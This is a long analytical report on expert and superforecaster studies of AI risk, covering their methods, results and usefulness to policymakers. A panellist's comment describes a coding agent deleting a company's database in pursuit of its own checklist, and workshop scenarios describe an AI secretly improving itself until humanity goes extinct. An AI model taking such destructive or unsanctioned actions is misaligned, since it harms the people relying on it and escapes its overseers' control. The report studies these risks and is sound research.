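The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes at the time. Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks, and both groups had expected slower progress on them. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
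|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but they did worse on climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but it came only in the first. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

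Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the whole group improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend. Many of the questions favoured these simple rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, a government that pays for an elicitation should also ask for the trend line, which costs almost nothing to produce.

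The forecasters who have been most accurate so far don't agree about 2100. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and every long-term risk estimate it examined. Karger had expected something like this, because participants who disagreed about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years, and similar forecasts earn similar scores. Early on, AI progress that will level off looks much like progress that will continue. The risk in 2100 also depends on laws, wars and safety research that have little to do with next year's benchmark scores.

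Even the outcome in 2100 will be weak evidence about which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%. If humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, and if it does not, no one will be left to evaluate the forecasts.

Some sceptics doubted the risk because they expected slow progress, so the benchmark results are a reason to raise the lower estimates somewhat, but they do not show by how much. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

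### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to keep a current record. Every month, LEAP surveys superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, including highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Respondents explain their answers but do not debate in teams, so LEAP cannot show whether argument changes minds. It can follow the same people over time, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests may help separate real changes of view from noise.

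In its first results, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if discussion had brought every expert to the same central estimate, about half the variation would have remained.

The experts disagreed widely on some questions. In one of the 2025 surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most outcomes. For instance, the median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

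The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

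The superforecasters gave the higher figure this time, so they do think AI could cause harm. They disagree with the experts mainly about whether that harm would become a global catastrophe.

For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, LEAP asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's summary reports only the experts' medians:

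| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% is below the tournament AI experts' unconditional forecast of 12%. LEAP recruited different people, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

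LEAP's respondents disagreed about whether harm would reach 10% of the population, and some expected that smaller disasters would first push governments to impose protections. Other answers also varied with the speed of AI progress. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress, against $46 billion under slow progress. These forecasts suit the modelling stage better than a single probability, since analysts can use the two speeds as scenarios. They don't show how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down, because slow and rapid worlds may differ in other ways.

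The exact wording of the questions matters more than a headline suggests. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because both models had already been released. An earlier question had asked respondents to predict how the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030, which is not quite the same as asking how likely each kind of progress is. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the results.

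### What to show a lay panel when experts disagree

A lay panel should see each group's median and the spread around it, because a single average would hide the disagreement. Karger warns that the truth may lie outside both groups' estimates. The panel should also learn how the organisers recruited the participants, because selection can skew the estimates in either direction. Some very worried experts may have thought the tournament a poor use of their time, while three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks too small to bother with.

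The way probabilities are presented can matter even more than whose they are. In a survey alongside the tournament, members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events and their odds, such as death by lightning, and the median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers later cut the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained. A panel should therefore see every small probability both as a percentage and as odds, next to a few familiar risks, some more likely and some less. Its members should also hear about this experiment, because whoever picks the familiar risks can push their estimates up or down.

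The panel does not need to produce its own probabilities. On the tournament's short-term questions, educated members of the public scored far below both informed groups. Panel members need to hear the reasons behind the forecasts, preferably from an expert and a sceptic who answer questions in the same room. They should learn, for instance, that both sides expect very capable AI this century, and that much depends on whether governments would act after a first serious accident. The panel can recommend steps that make such action more likely, whichever side is right.

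Karger, too, advises checking whether a decision changes when one group's forecast replaces the other's. Clancy did this for scientific research. He estimated that faster science is worth its dangers if the new biological threats it brings add less than about 0.12% to each person's annual risk of death. The tournament's forecasts implied an increase of between 0.002% and 0.04%, so by this estimate faster science was worth its dangers whichever group he believed, although some of his other results did depend on that choice.

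A lay panel could do the same with the estimates for AI catastrophe, 12% from the experts and 2% from the superforecasters. Suppose its members decide that a costly safety rule is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least half a percentage point. A rule that halves the risk would cut it by six points on the experts' figure and by one on the superforecasters', so the panel can recommend it without settling who is right. A rule that removes only a tenth of the risk would cut it by 1.2 points or by 0.2, so the disagreement affects the decision. The members then have to judge how much they would spend on protection that may hardly be needed.

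## A Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

The tournament treated AI mostly as a single danger over a long period. A government dividing a budget also needs to know which AI risks are gravest in the next few years and who could reduce them. Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, put these questions to 272 experts in late 2025 and published the answers in June 2026. Their Delphi study belongs to the expert stage. Panellists compared a world with extra safety measures to one without, but they didn't test any particular policy, and no lay panel weighed the results.

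### Three rounds in three months

The researchers emailed people from their database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or a public form where experts could volunteer. Everyone needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and 84% had both. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and only two people were from Africa. Nine worked at leading AI companies.

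In the first round, in September 2025, experts picked the risks they knew about from a list of 24 and rated them, with the option of giving written reasons. The list came from the AI Risk Repository, in which an MIT team had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. In October, each expert saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous written reasons, and could change any answer. In November they did this again with the October results. The rounds took place online, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three, whereas about half of the tournament's experts dropped out.

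The experts only read one another's comments, without the led discussion used in the IDEA protocol. This works with hundreds of people, but a bad argument can go unanswered for a month. The experts' answers were anonymous, but many of the panellists are named as authors on the paper, so their participation is public.

A language model summarised the comments, and panellists could open the originals underneath. One summary mentioned experts who thought AI has no true goals of its own. A panellist objected that a coding agent which deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. A Delphi study should produce exchanges like this, but this one also shows that panellists responded to the summaries, so a badly worded summary could have steered them.

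The survey software also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved the experts a lot of work. An unchanged rating may therefore come from someone who reconsidered and kept it, or from someone who clicked past the question.

### The severity scale and the two conditions

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The researchers chose a five-year period because it let experts reason from visible trends but left time for a jump in AI's abilities. They defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

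| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
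| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Suppose an expert assigns 5, 20, 40, 25 and 10 points to the five severity levels, from lowest to highest. The chance of catastrophe is then 10%, and the expected severity, which is the average level weighted by the points, is 3.15 out of 5. The researchers averaged both figures over everyone who rated the risk.

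Each expert did this under two conditions. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a figure such as a share of national income would anchor the experts while meaning little to them. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

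### What the experts answered

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race between companies or states), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so the ranking among these five is not very meaningful.

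With pragmatic mitigations, severity fell for every risk, but five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Experts in this field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | Over 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Over 10% | 11% |
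| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |

Far fewer than 272 experts rated each risk. The estimate for environmental harm, such as the energy use of data centres, comes from the 34 people who said they knew the subject. People often choose a subject because it worries them, so this estimate may be too high.

Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. One panellist thought companies could curb the race between them fairly easily, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurer and using it to police one another, but was less sure about races between countries. Another said power centralisation was hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

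The experts also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. AI users and affected non-users mostly had median ratings of 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but the affected non-users had median ratings of 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies had median ratings of 4 or 5 for responsibility. The companies that supply data and computing power were among the least vulnerable. The experts considered information, national security and finance the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

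Saeri and colleagues point out that this division is normal in safety. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, but manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent it. Aviation has liability, compulsory standards and inspectors to make those responsible act, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Some panellists had financial losses in mind, not the million deaths that many readers will picture when they see a 21% chance of catastrophe. After a pilot with six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some harms already exceed $10 billion every year. They cited the cybercrime estimates in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Several panellists then wrote of a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently because they had spread the $100 billion over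 five years. One said that AI-assisted cyberattacks had already passed that level.

On this reading, steady financial losses can amount to a catastrophe without any single disaster. American victims alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the answer depends heavily on how much of the world's cybercrime an expert attributes to AI. Another panellist noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing overall. The same panellist also asked how to classify a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale omits.

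A third objection was about what baseline to measure harm against. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The panellist asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only those in excess of the deaths expected under the most likely alternative, which might be an expensive test that the same patients could not get. The answer changes the severity rating for any technology that replaces an imperfect human practice.

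Other forecasts show how much the severity threshold matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought it more likely than not that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, but gave only a 5% chance, even with rapid AI progress, to one that killed over a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, whose threshold is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Its 37 forecasters gave 25%, with a range of 8% to 60%. The researchers call their estimates broadly consistent with such forecasts "within an order of magnitude", a loose test that would count 2% and 20% as consistent.

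### What the averages hide

The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is a mean, and a few high answers can raise a mean a lot. If eight experts out of ten say 2% and two say 60%, the mean is 13.6% and the median is 2%. This matters here because Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. One panellist gave governance failure 40%, while the panel's mean was about 14%. The tournament's headline figures were medians, which is another reason not to compare them directly with the panel's. The Delphi data are public, so a government could calculate the medians.

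The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the mean of 21.5%. The interval reflects how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts as a group are too worried or not worried enough. For false information, the interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the mean estimate among similar experts could be below 10%.

Readers also can't add the 24 probabilities together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the risks led to the same disaster, the chance could be as low as the study's largest single estimate, 21.5%. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers did not ask for a joint probability.

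Press reports also made a simpler mistake. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) stated that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the experts had given an average chance of about one in five that such capabilities would lead to catastrophe. That average doesn't show how many of them think AI could develop these capabilities, and nearly all of them might.

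### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 2%, 4%, 10%, 24% and 60%. They see that the average is 20%, and each moves halfway towards it. The new answers are 11%, 12%, 15%, 22% and 40%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, so the group looks more united, but its average is still 20%. If the true chance is 3%, that average is no more accurate than before, and the two experts who were nearly right are now further from the truth.

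Feedback improves accuracy when it gives experts a reason to change their ratings. One panellist raised their rating of schools' vulnerability from minimal to high after reading other comments, explaining that schools hold sensitive records and often lack the means to oversee many AI tools at once. But an expert who changes a rating because the chart shows that most others chose a different one adds no information, and the final ratings do not distinguish between these two kinds of change. Agreement also rises, without anyone changing their mind, if the experts furthest from the group are the most likely to drop out.

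The researchers tested for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, but not on the catastrophe estimates. The test required 90% of answers to fall within a point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it (an appendix puts the second figure at 50%). By this test, the experts agreed on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule probably explains part of the difference, because a median can be 5 ("extremely vulnerable", the top of the scale) only if about half the answers are 5, which is already close to the share the second requirement demands.

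All the experts could also name up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity.

Saeri and colleagues give several reasons why the probabilities may be too high. They chose participants for their subject expertise rather than their forecasting record, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and participants rated only the risks closest to their own work. These reasons don't show that the estimates are wrong, and the tournament's experts had forecast AI benchmark results more accurately than its superforecasters.

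The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's funding of the study is a less serious concern. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that the bank reviewed the design and that two of its staff sat on the panel. Two people out of 272 could hardly have changed the results, and Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

### Two conditions compared with many futures

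The second condition specifies no policy that a government could adopt, so having experts judge the same risks with and without protection was not a stress test. One expert may have pictured voluntary company standards and another compulsory tests before release. A panellist also objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody builds a nuclear plant on the principle that safety should be cheap.

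The experts also knew which condition was meant to be safer, so it is not surprising that estimated severity fell for all 24 risks, and by similar amounts (0.36 to 0.53 points). One panellist noticed that their own estimates had dropped by about five percentage points and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the gravest risks because those are easier to reduce, work on them has already begun, or high numbers have further to fall. Their data cannot separate these explanations, so a minister cannot use the drop to decide where money would do the most good.

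In the labelling example, simulating many futures showed when inspections would be useless. The Delphi results don't show when mitigations would fail. The experts may have considered just as many possibilities, but each expert merged them into one set of percentages, and the researchers then averaged the sets. A fall from 21.5% to 12% could mean that mitigations work moderately well in every future, or that they work very well if AI progresses slowly and fail if it progresses fast. In the latter case, a government would want a backup plan ready. To find out which is true, the researchers would have had to name the measures and vary the speed of progress, the number of companies that comply and other conditions separately.

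### What a lay panel could use

A lay panel could start from the plain definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and the interactive charts in its *Severity & Concern*. The charts show how the experts divided their percentages among the five levels in each condition. The organisers should also show the panel how much individual experts' answers differed.

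The panellists' written reasons may be more useful than the numbers. One panellist compared AI developers to knife makers, who would sell only blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Another compared them to social media platforms, which can stop false stories far more effectively than millions of users can. A third wrote that holding regulators responsible for AI risks is like holding judges responsible for crimes. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data will not settle. A lay panel could therefore discuss it directly.

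Its members could also reconsider a value judgement in the severity scale. The top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implicitly values a life at $100,000, and it also includes global democratic collapse. The researchers acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and say that a separate study should settle them. Members of the public might well rank the harms differently, which would change the order of some of the 24 risks.

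The panel would still have no options to choose between. The experts did not rate which measures would work, what they would cost or what new harm they might do. Those ratings require a panel that judges policies. The researchers nonetheless recommend regulation, liability and compulsory insurance, partly because a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management systems. They cite American dam safety guidelines. Dam engineers can draw on a long record of past failures, so the comparison strongly supports taking the estimates seriously but only weakly supports any particular law.

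In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, called the findings "a call to arms" for those who build and govern AI. Most of the uptake found so far is press coverage and advice to business. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* tells executives to examine AI risk in each of their business processes. It also quotes Peter Slattery, another researcher, as saying that the team does not claim the risks will definitely happen. The AI Risk Repository, the list of risks behind the study, has already reached government. Both the International AI Safety Report and Australia's proposal for mandatory AI guardrails cited it, according to *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, the University of Queensland's profile of one of the researchers.

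## Three expert panels that judged AI policy options

The 272 experts in the Delphi study estimated how serious 24 risks were, but nobody asked them which laws would reduce those risks. Three smaller panels have judged policies directly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a workshop in 2023, a group of European researchers surveyed specialists in 2024, and RAND ran a Delphi study in early 2025. The workshop used scenarios, but only to decide which questions to ask. All three belong to the expert stage, and none ran policy options through many simulated futures or put them to a lay panel.

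The panels judged three qualities. Effectiveness is how much a policy would reduce a risk once in force. Desirability is whether the policy would be good on balance, counting its costs and side effects. Feasibility is whether an authority could and would adopt and enforce it. A policy can do well on one and badly on another. For example, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) rates company ethics statements as easy to adopt but low in impact, and audits before release as high in impact but facing high barriers to widespread use.

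### Scenarios and forecasts at AI Pathways

Metaculus organised the two-day workshop, called AI Pathways, with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. According to Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, about 20 people took part, some of them specialists in AI or AI policy and the rest skilled forecasters. The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030:

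- "The Pause Perdures": society decides to keep AI near the level of GPT-4 and enforces the limit.
- "Gatekeeper": an international non-governmental organisation controls a single superintelligent system and supports an agreement that prevents rivals.
- "Accelerando, Diminuendo": competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
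- "Crash on Takeoff": a company secretly uses an AI system to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Both good scenarios include strict limits on AI and both bad ones lack them, so the set has no scenario in which lightly regulated AI turns out well or strict limits backfire. Stricter policies would nearly always look better when tested against this set.

The participants listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario, but did not test policies in the scenarios themselves. For the twenty or so most important developments, they identified American policies or agreements between AI companies that might affect them, and turned these into forecasting questions. Mixed teams of specialists and forecasters then answered the questions, most of which were about the chance of one event if another had happened. Each question was answered by five or six people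 on average. Metaculus reported the medians, warning that they had only "low to moderate resilience".

One set of forecasts concerned programs such as Auto-GPT, then new, which wrap a language model in software that lets it plan and act in repeated steps. The fear was that such a program would use the model to rewrite its own wrapper, then use the improved wrapper to write an even better one. A government could forbid this use of the model's API, the channel through which other software sends it requests. The participants put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them. They gave the restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027.

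Combining the three numbers gives the overall chance of self-improvement:

0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% = 88.4%

An advocate whose campaign raised the chance of adoption from 7% to 17% would lower this figure to 86.1%. A government that could impose the restrictions itself would expect to lower it to 67%. On these forecasts, the campaign would have a modest effect, much smaller than that of imposing the restrictions.

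Either way, the benefit is a smaller chance of self-improvement, and self-improvement is not itself a harm. The participants' median estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 was only 2%, so by that estimate no policy could have cut the risk by more than two percentage points.

They also considered side effects. They estimated a 68% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 if developers faced limits on the computing power used to train a model, compared with 51% without limits, because the limits would stop the leaders from pulling away. More competitors could make the race fiercer, but the group that examined this judged that slower progress would outweigh that effect.

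### Risk if a policy is adopted, and risk because it is adopted

The drop from 90% to 67% is the difference between two groups of imagined futures. The groups may differ in other ways besides API restrictions, so the restrictions may not explain the whole drop.

In another forecast, the workshop's participants gave a 5% chance that by 2027 the United States would adopt both API restrictions and export controls on language models, which would make it illegal to release the most powerful ones as open source. If it did, they put the chance of self-improvement at 60%. Out of 100 futures, then, seven have API restrictions, and five of those also have export controls. If self-improvement has a 67% chance across the seven and a 60% chance across the five, its chance in the two with only API restrictions is (7 × 67 − 5 × 60) ÷ 2, or about 85%.

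By this calculation, API restrictions alone lower the chance of self-improvement from 90% to about 85%. Most of the apparent benefit comes from cases in which the government also adopts export controls. The 85% is a rough figure, because medians from a handful of people may not be consistent with one another. But a minister who adopted only the API restrictions, expecting a drop of 23 percentage points, could get a much smaller one.

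The error can also make a useful policy look harmful. Participants thought a "moderate AI catastrophe" would make governments more willing to act. The threshold was low, since a disaster counted if it led a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants gave limits on computing power a 30% chance of adoption by 2025 if such a disaster came first, and 10% if it did not. The table uses these two figures. Everything else in it is invented, including the assumption that the limits reduce the later risk by a quarter in every future.

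| | After an early disaster | No early disaster | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Futures in which a government adopts limits | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Later risk where it does not | 40% | 8% | 22% |
| Later risk where it does | 30% | 6% | 24% |

The last column shows a higher risk in the futures with limits (24%) than in those without (22%), although the limits lower risk everywhere. This is because governments mostly adopt them in futures that were already dangerous. Measuring the limits' effect requires comparing the same 100 futures with and without them. The average risk would be 18% if every government adopted the limits and 24% if none did, so the limits lower it by six percentage points.

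Organisers who want the second kind of answer have to ask for it. They could ask forecasters to imagine that a government decides by tossing a coin, so that adoption reveals nothing else about the world. Or they could describe the situation on the day of the decision in detail and ask for the risk with and without the policy. With either method, the question is about the policy's effect, though the forecast may still be inaccurate.

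Checking conditional forecasts is harder still. If the United States doesn't adopt API restrictions by 2027, which the participants thought 93% likely, nobody can score the 67% forecast. Forecasts of adoption are easier to check, but they don't cover how long a policy will last, and a short-lived policy may have little effect. The participants saw a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included such a requirement, but President Trump rescinded the order 15 months later, in January 2025 (Hoover Institution, 2026).

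Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute intended the project to support American policymakers and planned another workshop for June 2023. No authority is known to have acted on the results. The method is still in use, and the Forecasting Research Institute now lists conditional policy forecasts among its main kinds of work.

### RAND's Delphi in the first weeks of a new presidency

RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked more broadly how law and policy could make an AI catastrophe less likely, whether it came from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports the judgements of 24 experts based in the United States, who rated 11 categories of measures online in three rounds in January and February 2025.

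The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of most policy categories to be uncertain. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, government restrictions on particular actors, and mandatory safety standards the least. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

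ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), an unsigned summary of the RAND report, adds average scores for how effective the measures would be on AI developers (3.3), users without bad intentions (3.0) and malicious users (2.3). These figures need caution, because the summary reports 16 experts where RAND reports 24, and reports that they rated nearly all the categories as desirable. The order is still plausible, because a company with assets and a reputation has much to lose from breaking a safety rule, while someone planning a biological attack is already willing to break more serious laws. Since rules aimed at users would do little to stop such a person, a government most worried about terrorism would need measures that act through developers, such as making models refuse dangerous requests.

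How promising a policy seems can also depend on whether anyone is likely to adopt it, as well as how effective it would be. RAND's experts ranked mandatory audits near the bottom, but the 2022 American analysis rated pre-release audits as high in impact. The two results are compatible if the experts thought audits would work but doubted that anyone would impose them. Incentives to disclose risks are easier to adopt but less effective. A company can start paying outsiders who find flaws in its models without waiting for Congress, and can promise not to sue researchers who test them in good faith, but neither step obliges it to delay a dangerous release.

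Over the three rounds, the experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. One likely reason is the political news. Trump took office on 20 January and rescinded Biden's order on AI within days, so experts who answered at the start of the study and again in February had new evidence about what Washington would accept. ThinkTankWeekly also links these doubts to the American political environment. Another possible reason is that the experts learned of obstacles they had not thought of by reading one another's comments. But RAND's main findings mention growing scepticism about feasibility in particular, and objections to the measures themselves should have made them seem less desirable too. Politics therefore seems the more important cause, though only a second panel that followed the news without any discussion could have separated the two.

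If politics was the cause, the feasibility ratings reflect an unusually unsettled time. When the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* was published in March 2025, the administration had not yet released its plan on AI. A government that uses such ratings should check when they were made as well as their average.

Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on the states, industry and non-governmental organisations. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both in effect in 2026, impose binding transparency and safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. The experts' low opinion of mandatory rules may therefore have reflected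 their view of Congress more than their view of such rules in general.

State regulation is also vulnerable. According to the Hoover Institution, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state regulation of AI, then released a legislative framework for Congress in March 2026. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

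None of these developments is known to have come from the RAND study, and California had passed its law before the study appeared. RAND's related *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* uses interviews and five tabletop exercises to describe how businesses and civil society can reduce AI risks where governments leave gaps.

### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The European study is a policy Delphi, a variant that maps the range of opinion on a policy question instead of seeking agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran it from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki and reported it in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They tested their questions on a group of experts in Brussels, then invited 203 specialists in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire that spring, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Twelve answered both,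 so 29 people took part in all. Most were academics, staff of think tanks and non-profits, or officials of the European Commission and Parliament. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

The researchers departed from the usual Delphi procedure. They gave the panel only general findings from the first round, did not ask anyone to revise an answer, and let new people join for the second round. The newcomers brought in more viewpoints, but these changes make the study closer to two linked surveys. It can't show whether experts would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons.

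In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for both desirability and probability. The table gives the average ratings for six developments that they rated more desirable than probable.

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
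| Public digital infrastructure at the core of Europe's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| An AI Act that stays suitable as AI advances | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe limits on larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this the "desirability-probability gap". They attribute it largely to the speed of AI development, which 81% of the experts thought would outpace governments over the next ten years, and to talk of an AI race, which makes some good options look like ways to lose the race.

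The gap is real but easy to exaggerate. A rating of 3 was neutral, so the experts considered citizen panels only slightly unlikely. The average probability ratings are also close together, and with about 22 answers each, a different sample of experts could easily have moved any of them by a quarter of a point. Severe limits on models were both the least probable and the least desired of the six items, so the experts did not simply consider the best ideas the least realistic.

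Their support for citizen participation was less firm than 4.14 suggests. When they ranked five priorities for AI governance, participation came last, behind transparency, safety evaluations, access to computing power and measures against concentrated power. However, its average rank of 3.14 was close to the top priority's 2.81, and some experts found the ranking questions hard to answer. On another question, 45% named the lack of ways for citizens to take part as one of the three most important gaps in European AI policy. The experts seem to have wanted participation without being sure of its purpose. One wrote that defining the decisions participation would feed into mattered even more.

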